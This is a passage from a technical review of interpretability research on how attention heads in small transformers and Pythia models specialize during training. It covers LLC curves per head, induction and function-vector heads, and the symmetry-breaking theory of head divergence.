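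Importance may explain part of the heads' final ordering by refined LLC. In the paper's comparisons, that ordering is very close to the ordering by resample ablation, which measures how much a head matters, and similar to the ordering by the trace of the Hessian, which measures the total curvature of the loss. If importance does explain part of the ordering, the curves would still be useful for recognizing types of head, but the claim that the high-scoring heads are more complex would be weaker. Repeating the estimates with weaker localization would help to separate importance from complexity, because a difference due to importance should shrink.

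### Code separates two induction heads

The refined LLC can also use a loss on text other than the training mixture. The researchers first tried this on the whole model, with children's stories, Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, several human languages and several programming languages. In most cases, the curve looked like the original shifted up or down, and only code changed its shape.

They then applied it to single heads. They expected multigram heads to have lower values on code, where many English phrases are rare, and induction heads to have higher values, because code often repeats variable names and syntax. Both predictions held in the second layer. On the Pile, the two induction heads finished with nearly identical values, but on code 1:6 finished clearly higher than 1:7, which suggested that 1:6 specializes in the kinds of repetition common in code.

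Ablation supports this reading. The tokens whose predictions worsen most without 1:6 tend to be in repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, while those most affected by removing 1:7 look more like ordinary language. The researchers say only that code may have influenced 1:6 significantly. Showing that code caused the split would require training the same model without code and checking whether the two heads still diverge.

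The multigram heads' lower values on code are harder to interpret. Training minimized the loss on the whole mixture, so the loss on code alone may still have a nonzero gradient with respect to a head's weights, which would lower the estimate. This could explain some of the gap between code and the Pile.

#### The second induction head forms later

The code curves also bend and peak several thousand steps later for 1:6 than for 1:7. At 102,400 tokens per step, a delay of 3,000 steps would be about 300 million tokens.

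To check that the delay was real, the researchers removed one induction head at each checkpoint and measured the token-loss difference, which then depended mainly on the other head. With head 1:7 removed, the model's gain from context appeared around the time the code curve of head 1:6 peaked. With 1:6 removed, the gain appeared earlier, around the time the curve of 1:7 peaked. A curve for the weights of both heads together peaked when the intact model's gain from context had finished growing.

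The stage in which induction heads form, LM4, lasts 8,500 steps, so it contains at least two events that appear as one in the curve for the whole model. The two induction heads don't simply duplicate each other, unlike many of the second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' transformer. But only two of the four runs that Wang and colleagues trained developed a second induction head, so this architecture and data don't always produce a division of labour between code and prose.

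### Phrases that move from one layer to the other

The labels so far describe heads at the end of training. The researchers also repeated the labelling at step 8,500, the end of LM3, and found that several heads had different roles then.

| Head | At step 8,500 | At step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Spreads its attention over earlier spaces, and predicts "ago" after "years" | Predicts common phrases, and "ago" only as the end of a word such as "Santiago" |
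| 1:0 | Has no apparent part in predicting "ago" | Predicts "ago" after a span of time |
| 0:7 | Completes words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", and "than" in comparisons | Helps predict closing brackets |
| 0:1, 0:4 | Predict simple phrases | Attend to the previous token |

By the end of training, head 1:1 had taken over the comparisons from 0:7. Anyone who tracked only broad types of head would miss such a move. Heads 0:0 and 0:7 are multigram heads at both checkpoints, but the phrases they help predict change almost completely. The moves could have happened at any time in the 41,500 steps between the two checkpoints.

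#### Less information about simple phrases

Until LM3, a two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model. Afterwards, heads in different layers could combine to predict more complicated phrases, which might displace simpler ones, so the researchers had reason to look for a change around that point.

To test for displacement, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the target for the refined LLC. The loss was the divergence between the next-token probabilities of the one-layer and two-layer models, so a head scores high only if its weights hold information about patterns that a one-layer model can also predict.

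These values follow the ordinary refined LLC early in training and begin to diverge from it around LM3. They start to fall in the first-layer multigram heads but continue to rise in the second layer. The second-layer values also fall in LM5, but by less. Induction and previous-token heads show a large relative decline too, which is easy to explain because they predicted simple phrases before taking up their later roles. The decline in the first-layer multigram heads is more surprising, because ablation shows that these heads help predict multigrams throughout training.

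The hypothesis is that these first-layer heads stop predicting some simple phrases directly and instead supply information to second-layer heads. Wang and colleagues call the combination a multigram circuit.

#### Testing the path to the bracket head

Head 1:5 provides the clearest case. On artificial sentences with parentheses, replacing its output with its average makes the closing parenthesis much harder to predict. To find out whether 1:5 depends on the first-layer multigram heads, the researchers used path patching, an intervention that damages one route through the model and leaves the others intact:

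1. Run the model with the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and record the output of 1:5.
2. Run the intact model on the same text, but insert the recorded output of 1:5.
3. Measure how much the loss on the closing bracket rises.

For nested pairs, such as a quotation inside parentheses, the loss starts to rise at about the time the researchers expected the heads to change roles. For a single pair, the same intervention harms prediction during LM4 but has only a small effect by the end of training. The model therefore seems to rely little on the first layer to track one open bracket, but more to match two in the right order.

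The experiment ablates the first-layer multigram heads as a group, so it doesn't show how much 0:7 alone contributes. The main evidence linking 0:7 to 1:5 is that removing either head at the end of training worsens predictions of the same kinds of brackets. Head 0:7 also spreads its attention widely, whereas 1:5 attends mostly to the opening bracket. This would fit 0:7 gathering information about the surrounding text and 1:5 using it, but it would also fit other divisions of work.

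K-composition scores, which measure how strongly a second-layer head's keys read from a first-layer head's output, provide supporting evidence. Scores between multigram heads in the two layers decline during LM2. During LM4 they rise together, while scores between multigram and induction heads begin to fall. Each first-layer head's scores with the second-layer multigram heads change in almost the same way.

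The timing is more persuasive than the size of these scores. The plotted scores for the first-layer multigram heads run from roughly 0.02 to 0.08, about half the range for the previous-token heads. Two unrelated matrices in a space of 256 dimensions would score about 1/√256, or 0.06, so the rise in LM4 may only bring the multigram heads back to about the level expected by chance. Path patching gives much stronger evidence that the heads work together, because it changes the computation and measures the result.

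### Do heads that compute differently develop differently?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the clusters that "heads which compute differently, develop differently". The evidence comes from sixteen heads in one run, with some support from three more runs.

Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the results, settling on three and four for the first layer and two and four for the second. Standard measures of cluster quality did not help, probably because each layer has only eight curves. Labelling the heads also involved judgement, and according to the paper's contribution statement, one author both led the classification of the heads and performed the clustering analyses. The labels could still be right, and the induction and previous-token heads have clear attention patterns. These choices matter more for the finer distinctions among multigram heads, where someone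 who has seen the curves might be more likely to find a matching difference in the text.

The extra runs provide a better test, because the researchers applied clusters from the first run to heads that had played no part in making them. All four runs used the same architecture and kind of data, but different heads took on each role:

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
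|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The clusters mostly carried over across runs, with two exceptions in the first layer. A previous-token head in run 2 fell into the current-token cluster, and the current-token head in run 3 did not separate from the other heads. The result supports the idea that each type of head has a characteristic curve, at least within this small architecture.

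The stages were less consistent across runs. Some runs had no LM3, the stage in which the LLC of the whole model falls, although the curves of the multigram heads always began to fall after LM2. Hoogland and colleagues found LM3 in all five of their runs. The two teams used different sampler settings, and Wang and colleagues think these settings affected the stage boundaries even in the first run, so the disagreement may come from the measurement.

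#### Curvature and ablation as independent checks

If the curves reflect real differences between heads, other measures should detect some of them. The Hessian trace is a useful comparison because it uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby points. An error in one method is therefore unlikely to appear in the other.

The Hessian trace agrees in part with the LLC. The current-token head stands out by the size of its trace, and the traces of the previous-token heads plateau until those heads compose most strongly with the induction heads. In the second layer, however, where the LLC clusters are clearest, the trace is ambiguous. Head 1:7 is distinct because its trace peaks later, but 1:6 could just as well belong with the multigram heads. The trace is also noisier than the LLC, especially on code.

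Ablation gives a similar result. The effect of removing 1:7 increases sharply during LM4, but 1:6 is harder to distinguish from the multigram heads. Ablation separates 0:0 from the other first-layer multigram heads better than the refined LLC does. For most of training, removing 0:0 has a much larger effect than removing the others, and the effects become similar only in LM5. This is consistent with 0:0 attending to spaces early in training.

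The independent checks therefore give stronger evidence that 1:7 differs from the multigram heads than that 1:6 does. A stricter test of the general claim would fix the clustering method and the number of groups in advance, use many more runs, and have people who hadn't seen the curves do the labelling.

### When the data affects induction

The refined LLC measures how sensitive the loss is to one head. It doesn't measure which pieces of training text shape the head, or when they do so. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) takes up that question with the same kind of sampler. The researchers move the weights at random around a checkpoint, record the loss on individual tokens, and define the influence of token i on token j as

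influence = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

If the changes that raise the loss on one token usually raise it on the other, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so extra training on the first token should lower the loss on the second.

The theory predicts a peak in influence when a model switches between two solutions. If the sampler finds the first solution with probability π and the second with probability 1 − π, the covariance includes the extra term

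π(1 − π) × dᵢ × dⱼ

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences between the two solutions in the average loss on each token. With a difference of 3 nats for both tokens, the term is 0.09 at π = 0.99, 0.81 at 0.9 and 2.25 at 0.5. It is largest in the middle of the switch and for the tokens on which the solutions differ most. In practice the sampler stays close to one checkpoint and may never reach the other solution, so the formula explains why one might look for a peak but doesn't guarantee one.

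An experiment with a small linear network confirmed that the influence of one training example on another can change during training. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Training on "dog" at first helped the network learn "sparrow" and later hindered that learning. Retraining the network without "dog" gave the same pattern.

In language models, the researchers tracked repeated sequences. In the public checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, influence among induction tokens begins to change at step 128, strengthens for about 30,000 steps and then weakens. In a retrained copy with more closely spaced checkpoints, influence jumped only for repeated tokens, so the jump isn't a general change in how losses vary. The copy was trained on the Pile in a different order and on different hardware, so its timing need not match the public model's.

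#### Extra weight on repetition at different times

To test whether timing affects how the heads themselves form, the researchers trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. Every run used the same random initialization and data order.

Without extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight at steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 made the induction score rise quickly during the window, and heads formed as early as step 5,000. Extra weight in a window starting at step 2,000 had little effect on when the heads formed, and in the earliest windows it delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. This matches the pattern of influence measured in the unmodified run, which began to fall quickly only after about step 2,000.

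More repetition in the training signal therefore doesn't always help. One possible reason is that the rest of the circuit isn't ready in the early windows, but the researchers didn't test this, and it wouldn't explain why extra weight does lasting harm. The evidence is thin, since every run used the same random start, and the paper reports five runs but lists six windows. Still, the experiment shows that the same data can speed up or delay a head's formation depending on when the model sees it.

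### Susceptibilities link each head to each token

Influence connects tokens with other tokens and leaves out the heads. A susceptibility connects a single head with a single token in its context. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, measured susceptibilities in the same sixteen-head model. In outline, they move one head's weights at random and track how the overall loss and the loss on the chosen token vary together:

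χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss from the head's weights, loss on the token − overall loss)

A negative value means that changes to the head that harm the model tend to harm its prediction of this token especially, so the head probably helps predict it. A positive value means that such changes tend to make the token more likely relative to the rest, so the head normally suppresses it.

Apart from a constant factor, a susceptibility approximates how fast the head's refined LLC would change if that token appeared in that context slightly more often in the training text. Replacing the Pile with code was a large change of this kind, and susceptibilities break such a change down into single tokens.

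The researchers computed the values for 260,000 tokens, producing a table with 16 columns. They looked for patterns in the table using principal component analysis and UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. The main pattern, in which all heads help or suppress a token together, accounts for 95% of the variation at the end of training. All the differences between heads lie in the remaining 5%.

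The second component accounts for only 2.6% of the variation, but it is related to the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues had earlier analyzed each layer separately and found that the second component singled out the previous-token, current-token and induction heads in all four runs. In the combined table, this component's share of the variation among induction tokens rises from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. Susceptibilities therefore recover the circuit without attention scores, although the researchers already knew which heads to expect.

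#### A pattern without a head of its own

The more novel finding is a cluster of spacing tokens that has separated from the rest of the UMAP by the end of LM3. These tokens are spaces or line breaks that follow other spaces, and by the end of training their position in the UMAP depends on how many spaces came before. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned to distinguish and count runs of spaces. They call the cluster the "spacing fin". It appears in all four training runs but separates early only in runs 1 and 2.

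No single head appears to be responsible for counting spaces. The earlier labels are consistent with this, since five of the sixteen heads (0:0, 0:4, 0:7, 1:1 and 1:2) have some connection with spaces but none has spacing as its type. Giving each head one label would miss a function spread across many heads. The researchers can't yet explain how the counting works. The tokenizer probably makes it more prominent by leaving many spaces as separate tokens.

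They also describe the overall picture as strikingly similar in all four runs, although different heads take on the roles. This suggests that the set of roles is more predictable than which head takes each one. But UMAP can distort distances, and the dominant shared component would make the pictures look alike even if the smaller differences between heads varied from run to run. The measured averages for each kind of token are better evidence, and they also have similar shapes across runs.

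### How far the tools have scaled

The detailed account of sixteen heads comes from a model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues called it an open question whether UMAP pictures of susceptibilities would reveal structure in larger models. The largest model in the influence measurements was a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, which has MLPs, but those measurements averaged over kinds of tokens and didn't assign influence to individual heads.

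*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* and *Patterning in Practice* have since applied the same kind of sampling to much larger models. The small study was informative because it combined a curve for every head over the whole of training with labels for what each head did, and neither later paper provides both.

Pythia 1B would be a natural model to try this on. Clustering its 128 heads by type would be a harder test, and its MLPs could take over some of the phrase storage that distinguishes multigram heads in the two-layer model.

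## Why heads that start alike end up with different jobs

A transformer's design doesn't assign jobs to its heads. The heads in a layer have the same shape, read the same residual stream and train on the same text. Yet the sixteen heads that Wang and colleagues studied ended up doing different work, and even the two induction heads came to behave differently on code. To diverge like this, heads need a small initial difference and a training signal that enlarges it.

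### Identical heads stay identical

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the weights of two of them leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 3 of a layer to do the same work in two separately trained models.

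If two heads had exactly the same weights, they would attend to the same tokens and produce the same output. A small change to either would have the same effect on the loss, so gradient descent would update both in the same way at every step. Random training batches wouldn't make them diverge, because both heads process the same batch. Heads receive different updates because they start with different random weights.

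They don't guarantee that the heads will diverge, though. Let d be the difference between two heads along some direction in their weights. Swapping the heads turns d into −d without changing the loss, so the loss has zero slope at d = 0, which must be either the bottom of a valley or the top of a ridge. In a valley, training makes the heads more alike. On a ridge, the difference grows exponentially:

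d(t) = d(0) e^(rt)

If the growth rate r is 0.1 per step, a difference of 0.01 between the two heads takes about 46 steps to reach 1, and after the first 23 it is only 0.1. Starting from a difference of 0.001 adds just 23 steps. A plot of the two heads would show one line that suddenly splits, even though the growth rate never changed. Induction circuits can also change abruptly, but there the cause is the product of several small weights, and a smaller start can delay the jump much more.

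### A task in which heads first move together

Whether the heads sit in a valley or on a ridge depends on the task. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a task for which the answer can be calculated. Each input is a sequence of tokens, and each token is a list of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal is a weighted sum of a few hidden directions, which are the same in every sequence, though their weights can vary. In the "flipping spike" version, there are two directions. The weight of one always has the same sign, and the weight of the other is positive or negative at random.

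The model is a single attention layer with no value matrices, residual stream or MLPs. Each head has one trainable vector, scores every token by its dot product with that vector, and applies a softmax to the scores. It returns the average of the tokens weighted by these softmax values, and the model averages the outputs of all its heads.

At first, every head improves by turning towards the constant direction, because that direction marks the right token in every sequence. The length of this phase does not depend on D. When it ends, the heads' alignments with the hidden directions differ only by amounts of order 1/√D.

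The flipping direction can't attract all the heads at once. To see why, suppose that the constant direction is missing, the signal is very strong and the sequence has ten tokens. A head that points towards the positive sign finds the right token in half the sequences and picks a wrong one in the other half. The loss for two heads, measured as the squared error per number in the token, is then:

| What the two heads do | Loss |
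|---|---|
| Spread their attention evenly | 0.9 |
| Both point towards the same sign | 1.0 |
| Point towards opposite signs | 0.5 |

When the heads point in opposite directions, one of them attends to the right token in every sequence, so the output is half right. Moving the heads apart is much better than leaving them where they are, and moving them in the same direction is worse. The heads therefore start at an unstable point, where small differences between them grow.

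The alignment of a random starting vector with any particular direction is about 1/√D, or 0.01 when D is 10,000. Because the growth is exponential, the time before the heads diverge is proportional to log √D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads began to align with the constant direction after about one unit of training time and diverged after about ten. With D = 1,000,000, they should take about 1.5 times as long to diverge.

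When hidden directions differ in strength, the heads learn them from strongest to weakest. Sagitova and colleagues compare this to how language models learn token pairs before longer phrases and induction. The analogy is loose because the hidden directions are independent, whereas an induction head can't work until a previous-token head supplies its keys.

The mathematical results apply in the limit of infinite D, with the numbers of tokens, heads and directions fixed. They also assume very small learning steps and fresh data in every batch. The proof that the heads diverge needs a weak constant signal and small starting weights, although simulations show the same behaviour with larger ones. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that in this limit the heads diverge at a sharply defined moment.

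#### Comparison with earlier theory

Earlier theoretical work on head specialization mostly studied models that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. Sagitova and colleagues compare their results with two such analyses. In the first, which used linear attention (attention without softmax), heads align one after another with the main directions of variation in the data. In the second, which used softmax attention on several regression tasks at once, each head came to handle one task after a short emergence phase.

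In all three analyses, heads specialize in stages, but the analyses differ on whether each head ends up with a single job. In the token-finding task, softmax heads learn mixtures of directions. For example, when there are two directions and the sign of each varies, the heads settle on the four combinations of signs, so no head handles one direction alone.

They also differ on the effect of spare heads. In the regression analyses, spare heads do no harm in the limit. In the token-finding task they do harm, because softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one. A head that doesn't match the signal puts its weight on irrelevant tokens, which is why the best loss in the table above is still 0.5. Softmax variants that let a head switch off reached a lower error. Heads in a language model can do something similar by attending to the first token, but this toy layer has no such token.

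#### Heads can differ without having different jobs

Online training uses fresh data at every step, so it doesn't separate how long heads take to specialize from how much data they need. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training the same kind of layer to convergence on datasets of fixed size. Heads specialized only when the number of sequences, relative to D, exceeded a threshold.

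When the penalty on large weights was weak, two heads trained on an intermediate amount of data also had different weights but identical alignment with the hidden directions. They differed because they had fitted accidental features of the training sequences. Different weights or attention patterns are therefore not enough to show that two heads do different work. Researchers also need to test whether the difference helps on new data.

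Catteau and colleagues found a similar threshold in small versions of BERT, a model that predicts masked words. They trained the models on different amounts of data and measured how well the best head's attention followed grammatical relations between words. This score rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the models' error changed abruptly over the same range. The results are averages over five runs per size, and a finite experiment can't establish a true phase transition. The theory assumes replica symmetry, a property from statistical physics that nobody has proved for this model, but the theory's predictions match the simulations.

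### Two heads that divide a range of numbers

Researchers can read how two heads divide their work directly from the weights of a sorting model. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads and no MLPs on lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model sees the list, then a separator, and has to write the numbers in ascending order. If the last number written was 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15, a head should attend to 12 and copy it.

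During the first hundred or so steps, the loss falls steeply and the LLC rises. Then both level off while the two heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. After that, the heads divide the numbers into separate blocks, and both the loss and the LLC fall, so the model becomes more accurate and simpler.

#### Why dividing the work can be simpler

Counting the weights that matter shows how this can happen. Suppose a head needs one precisely set weight for each number it handles, and one more weight can switch off its output for a whole range. If two heads both handle the same 50 numbers, 100 weights have to be right. Each weight adds ½ to the LLC, so the LLC is 50. If each head handles a different 25 numbers and switches off its output for the other 25, its weights for those other 25 no longer matter. Then only 52 weights have to be right, 50 for the numbers and 2 for the switches, and the LLC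 is 26.

By this count, a single head that handled everything would be simpler still, at 51 weights, but two heads can be more accurate. To attend to 12 instead of 15, a head has to give 12 a higher score, and its scores have to decline steadily across the range it covers. If the scores can span 10 units in total, they can drop by 0.2 per number over a range of 50 numbers. The scores of 12 and 15 then differ by 0.6, and 12 gets only 65% of the attention the two share. Over a block of 10 numbers, the scores can drop by 1 per number, and 12 gets 95%.

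Urdshals and Urdshals found the pattern this explanation predicts. The closer together the numbers in the training lists were, the smaller the blocks became. The average gap between neighbouring numbers varied more than tenfold, but that gap multiplied by the steepness of the scores stayed roughly constant.

The heads still divided the numbers, though less cleanly, without weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training and might be expected to favour simple solutions. But a model with only one head also showed a slight fall in the LLC, so part of the fall in the two-head model may be unrelated to dividing the work. Urdshals and Urdshals chose sampling settings for which small changes made little difference to the estimate. This makes it less likely that the fall is an artefact, but the usual doubts about estimating the LLC during training still apply.

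#### When the heads don't divide the work

Other training lists led to other arrangements. For lists with a similar average gap, the result depended on how much the gaps varied:

| Variation in the gaps | Final arrangement |
|---|---|
| Small | One head sorts, and the other almost switches off |
| Medium | One head copies every number, and the other weakly suppresses the same numbers |
| Large | The heads divide the numbers between them |

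Removing the suppressing head, which looks redundant, didn't change the model's accuracy but raised the loss slightly, apparently because the head makes the model more confident in answers that are already correct. In models with three or four heads, two usually divided the numbers between them, while the others either copied or suppressed the whole range.

The roles that heads take also depend on the model's earlier training. When Urdshals and Urdshals continued training a model with divided heads on lists with smaller gaps, one head turned into a suppressor. Training a model with a suppressor on the original lists didn't bring the division back. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the suppressing solution is harder to leave because its LLC is much lower. If so, two models trained on the same two kinds of data in a different order could end up with different heads.

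### What the data decide and what chance decides

The data in the sorting task largely determine which jobs exist. The number of blocks varied by at most one across three random starts. Similarly, the same types of head appeared in all four of Wang and colleagues' language model runs, but under different head numbers.

Trott tested this on previous-token heads, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, though the agreement in timing is approximate because the checkpoint before step 1,000 is step 512. A single curve for all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The larger models reached higher scores and started somewhat earlier. The identity and layer of the strongest head varied much more.

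#### Six runs of the same model

For *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion to the study of OLMoE and Pythia 1B, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times. The model had eight layers of 16 heads and learned from simple children's stories. A tenth of the examples also contained a memory test, in which a sentence gave a secret code and the model had to repeat it after some other text.

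To find the heads that retrieve the code, Xu measured how much each head's output at the question varied across 2,000 examples. A head that retrieves the code produces a different output for each code, while one that always attends to the same place produces much the same output every time. In the run with seed 42, the outputs of four heads varied along about 2 directions at step 400 and about 22 at step 800. These heads attended to the code far more than to other positions.

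All six runs learned the task, but the method picked out different heads in each (numbered from zero):

| Seed | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3, 6, 14, 15 | – | – | – |
| 271 | – | – | 1, 10 | 9, 15 |
| 149 | – | – | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 13 |
| 256 | – | 10 | 2, 4 | 6, 13 |
| 123 | – | 5 | 5, 11 | 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | – | 7, 14, 15 | – | 0, 5 |

Some heads, such as head 13 in layer 7, are used in more than one run. Across all pairs of runs, there are five cases in which both runs use the same head. Picking the same number of heads at random within each layer would also give about five, so the repeats don't suggest that particular heads are suited to the job.

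The symmetry between heads can't explain the choice of layer, since heads in different layers aren't interchangeable. Five of the six runs mainly used late layers, while seed 42 used the first. Once some heads can do the task, the others may reduce the loss very little by learning it too, so small differences in which heads learn it first could determine which layer is used. Xu didn't test this.

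In the seed 42 model, removing the four heads it used (heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0) at step 4,000 lowered accuracy on the memory test from 84% to 15%. Removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect, and neither did removing the heads that the seed 271 model used. The reverse test gave a less clear result. At step 2,000, the seed 271 model scored 53%, which fell to 27% when its own late heads were removed and to 25% when the four heads from seed 42 were removed instead.

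Xu concludes that both models use those four heads in layer 0. That would be quite a coincidence, since there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16. A simpler explanation is that removing almost any four heads from layer 0 harms the seed 271 model, because every later layer receives their output. Xu's control for this model removed heads only from layers 6 and 7, so it can't rule this out. In the caption of the summary figure, Xu also describes swaps of this kind as having no effect, which contradicts the 25%.

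The difference between the runs may affect how well the model performs, as well as which heads perform the task. On a harder version of the test, with longer gaps and distracting text, the seed 271 model reached 66% and the seed 42 model 33%. Xu links this to the broader circuit in the seed 271 model, but comparing two runs can't separate the circuit's effect from that of other differences between them.

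#### Matching heads across many runs

Xu trained only the 51-million-parameter model more than once, so the six runs don't show how much heads vary in models trained only on ordinary text. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this variation in 26 model configurations with 2 to 12 layers. They trained most configurations 50 times and the 12-layer ones five times. They matched each head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run whose attention patterns on 100 prompts were most similar. A similarity score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

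In an eight-layer model, the average score was close to 1.0 near the start, fell to about 0.70 in the middle layers, and rose again towards the end. Longer prompts lowered the scores. The scores differ between layers partly because some layers have more similar heads than others. Bali and colleagues found that early and late layers contain many similar heads, so a head there can have a good match even if the particular jobs vary. Middle layers contain the most distinctive heads, which makes a match harder to find.

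Training settings also affect how much heads vary by chance between runs of the same architecture on the same text. Heads matched substantially better across runs with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, than with plain Adam.

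## The change from induction to function-vector heads, and the fading of in-context learning

Attention heads don't always keep the roles they acquire. In seven Pythia models, some of the heads that scored high on induction early in training had become function-vector (FV) heads by the end. FV heads output an encoding of the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Small transformers trained on an artificial task learned to use the examples in the prompt but later stopped using them, even though the loss kept falling.

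Both findings suggest that induction might be a phase models pass through. For language models, the case for this weakened in 2025, when a training experiment removed most of the reward for copying and FV heads still formed.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Researchers earlier attributed few-shot learning to induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reported that ablating as few as 1% of these heads substantially lowered a model's ability to learn from examples. Leaving the heads in place and blocking only the induction pattern in their attention lowered performance by a similar amount.

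Yin and Steinhardt at first got a similar result in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. As they ablated more heads, the drop in accuracy came closer to the drop from ablating FV heads, because the two sets of heads overlapped more.

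"Ablation with exclusion" limits this overlap by sparing the heads that rank in the top 2% for the other type, about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way did about as much harm as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered few-shot accuracy substantially, and the gap between the FV and induction ablations widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both types mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others.

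The exclusion shows that heads with a high induction score and a low FV score matter little, but it leaves open what the induction pattern contributes in heads that score high on both. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", the last colon has two earlier copies, and the tokens after them are the answers "cold" and "short". An induction head at the last colon therefore attends to the answers. A head would also have to attend to the answers to identify the task as opposites. Blocking this attention would stop a head from copying an answer and from identifying the task, so the 2024 blocking result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's.

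Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on three newer models with a dense reference size of 3 billion parameters. One is an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The "grown" model starts with four layers and reaches 36 by duplicating blocks of layers during training. The "looped" model applies one block of layers twice. In all three, ablating FV heads hurt few-shot performance more, and ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. When they ablated 9% of the heads, the harm from losing FV heads levelled off after the first few tokens, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing with position. This fits the two measures, since later tokens have more earlier text for a head to copy.

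### Some FV heads began as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt then scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. The strongest induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply, then stayed flat or declined slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens or 11% of the run, and their scores rose gradually until the end. With only eight checkpoints, these timings can only be narrowed to the interval between two checkpoints. Kapl and colleagues also found that FV heads emerge later than induction heads.

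Single heads show the change more directly. In one FV head that Yin and Steinhardt plotted, the induction score was high early in training and fell as the FV score rose. They found many such heads among their models' final FV heads. Early in training, these heads' induction scores matched those of heads that remained induction heads.

They describe the change as one-way, based on heads chosen by their scores at the end of training. Some heads that ended in the top 2% by function-vector (FV) score had high induction scores earlier, but the heads that ended in the top 2% by induction score had low FV scores at every checkpoint.

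The order in which the two scores rise could produce much of this asymmetry. No head has a high FV score at step 1,000, when induction heads form, so no head could start as an FV head and then learn induction. A head could change from FV to induction only after step 16,000, while FV scores were generally rising. The absence of such changes is therefore weak evidence that FV heads are a more advanced form that heads don't leave.

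A comparison group would also help show whether early induction heads are especially likely to become FV heads. Xu found that dominant induction heads in billion-parameter models lose the induction pattern, so a falling induction score isn't unique to future FV heads. One could take all heads with strong induction at step 1,000 and compare the share that became FV heads with the share among other heads in the same layers. If the share is no higher among the early induction heads, layer position alone could explain the overlap.

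### A stepping stone, or several functions in one head

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. One is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, and that the model first learns this simple mechanism, which gives it some ability to use examples, and later replaces it with a better one. This would explain why some induction heads become FV heads, why FV heads appear later and in slightly deeper layers, and why few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear and keeps improving afterwards. It doesn't explain the FV heads whose induction score was low throughout training.

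The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head that seems to change roles would then have several at once, and its induction score would fall because its attention is spread over more kinds of target. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the induction target and 20% on everything else. If it comes to attend equally strongly to the first token, its attention divides 4:4:1 between the induction target, the first token and everything else. The induction target's share falls to 44%, although the query and key match as well as before.

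Yin and Steinhardt argue against this second conjecture because ablating FV heads without significant induction scores still does serious harm, whereas a combined mechanism should make such heads less important. But in Pythia 6.9B, they excluded only the 20 strongest induction heads from the ablation. In most of their models, FV heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, which in this model means ranks of about 51 to 102. Many of the ablated FV heads would therefore have had higher induction scores than 90% of the model's heads. Their absolute scores may still be low, because most heads score close to zero. The objection would be stronger if the ablation had been limited to FV heads with induction scores near zero.

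The stepping-stone idea is somewhat plausible because an induction head already attends to the answers in a few-shot prompt. Training would only have to change the head's output from a copy of the answer to an encoding of the task. But the score that fell in Pythia measures attention to the induction target, so the head's attention must have changed as well, at least on repeated random tokens.

#### What the FV score groups together

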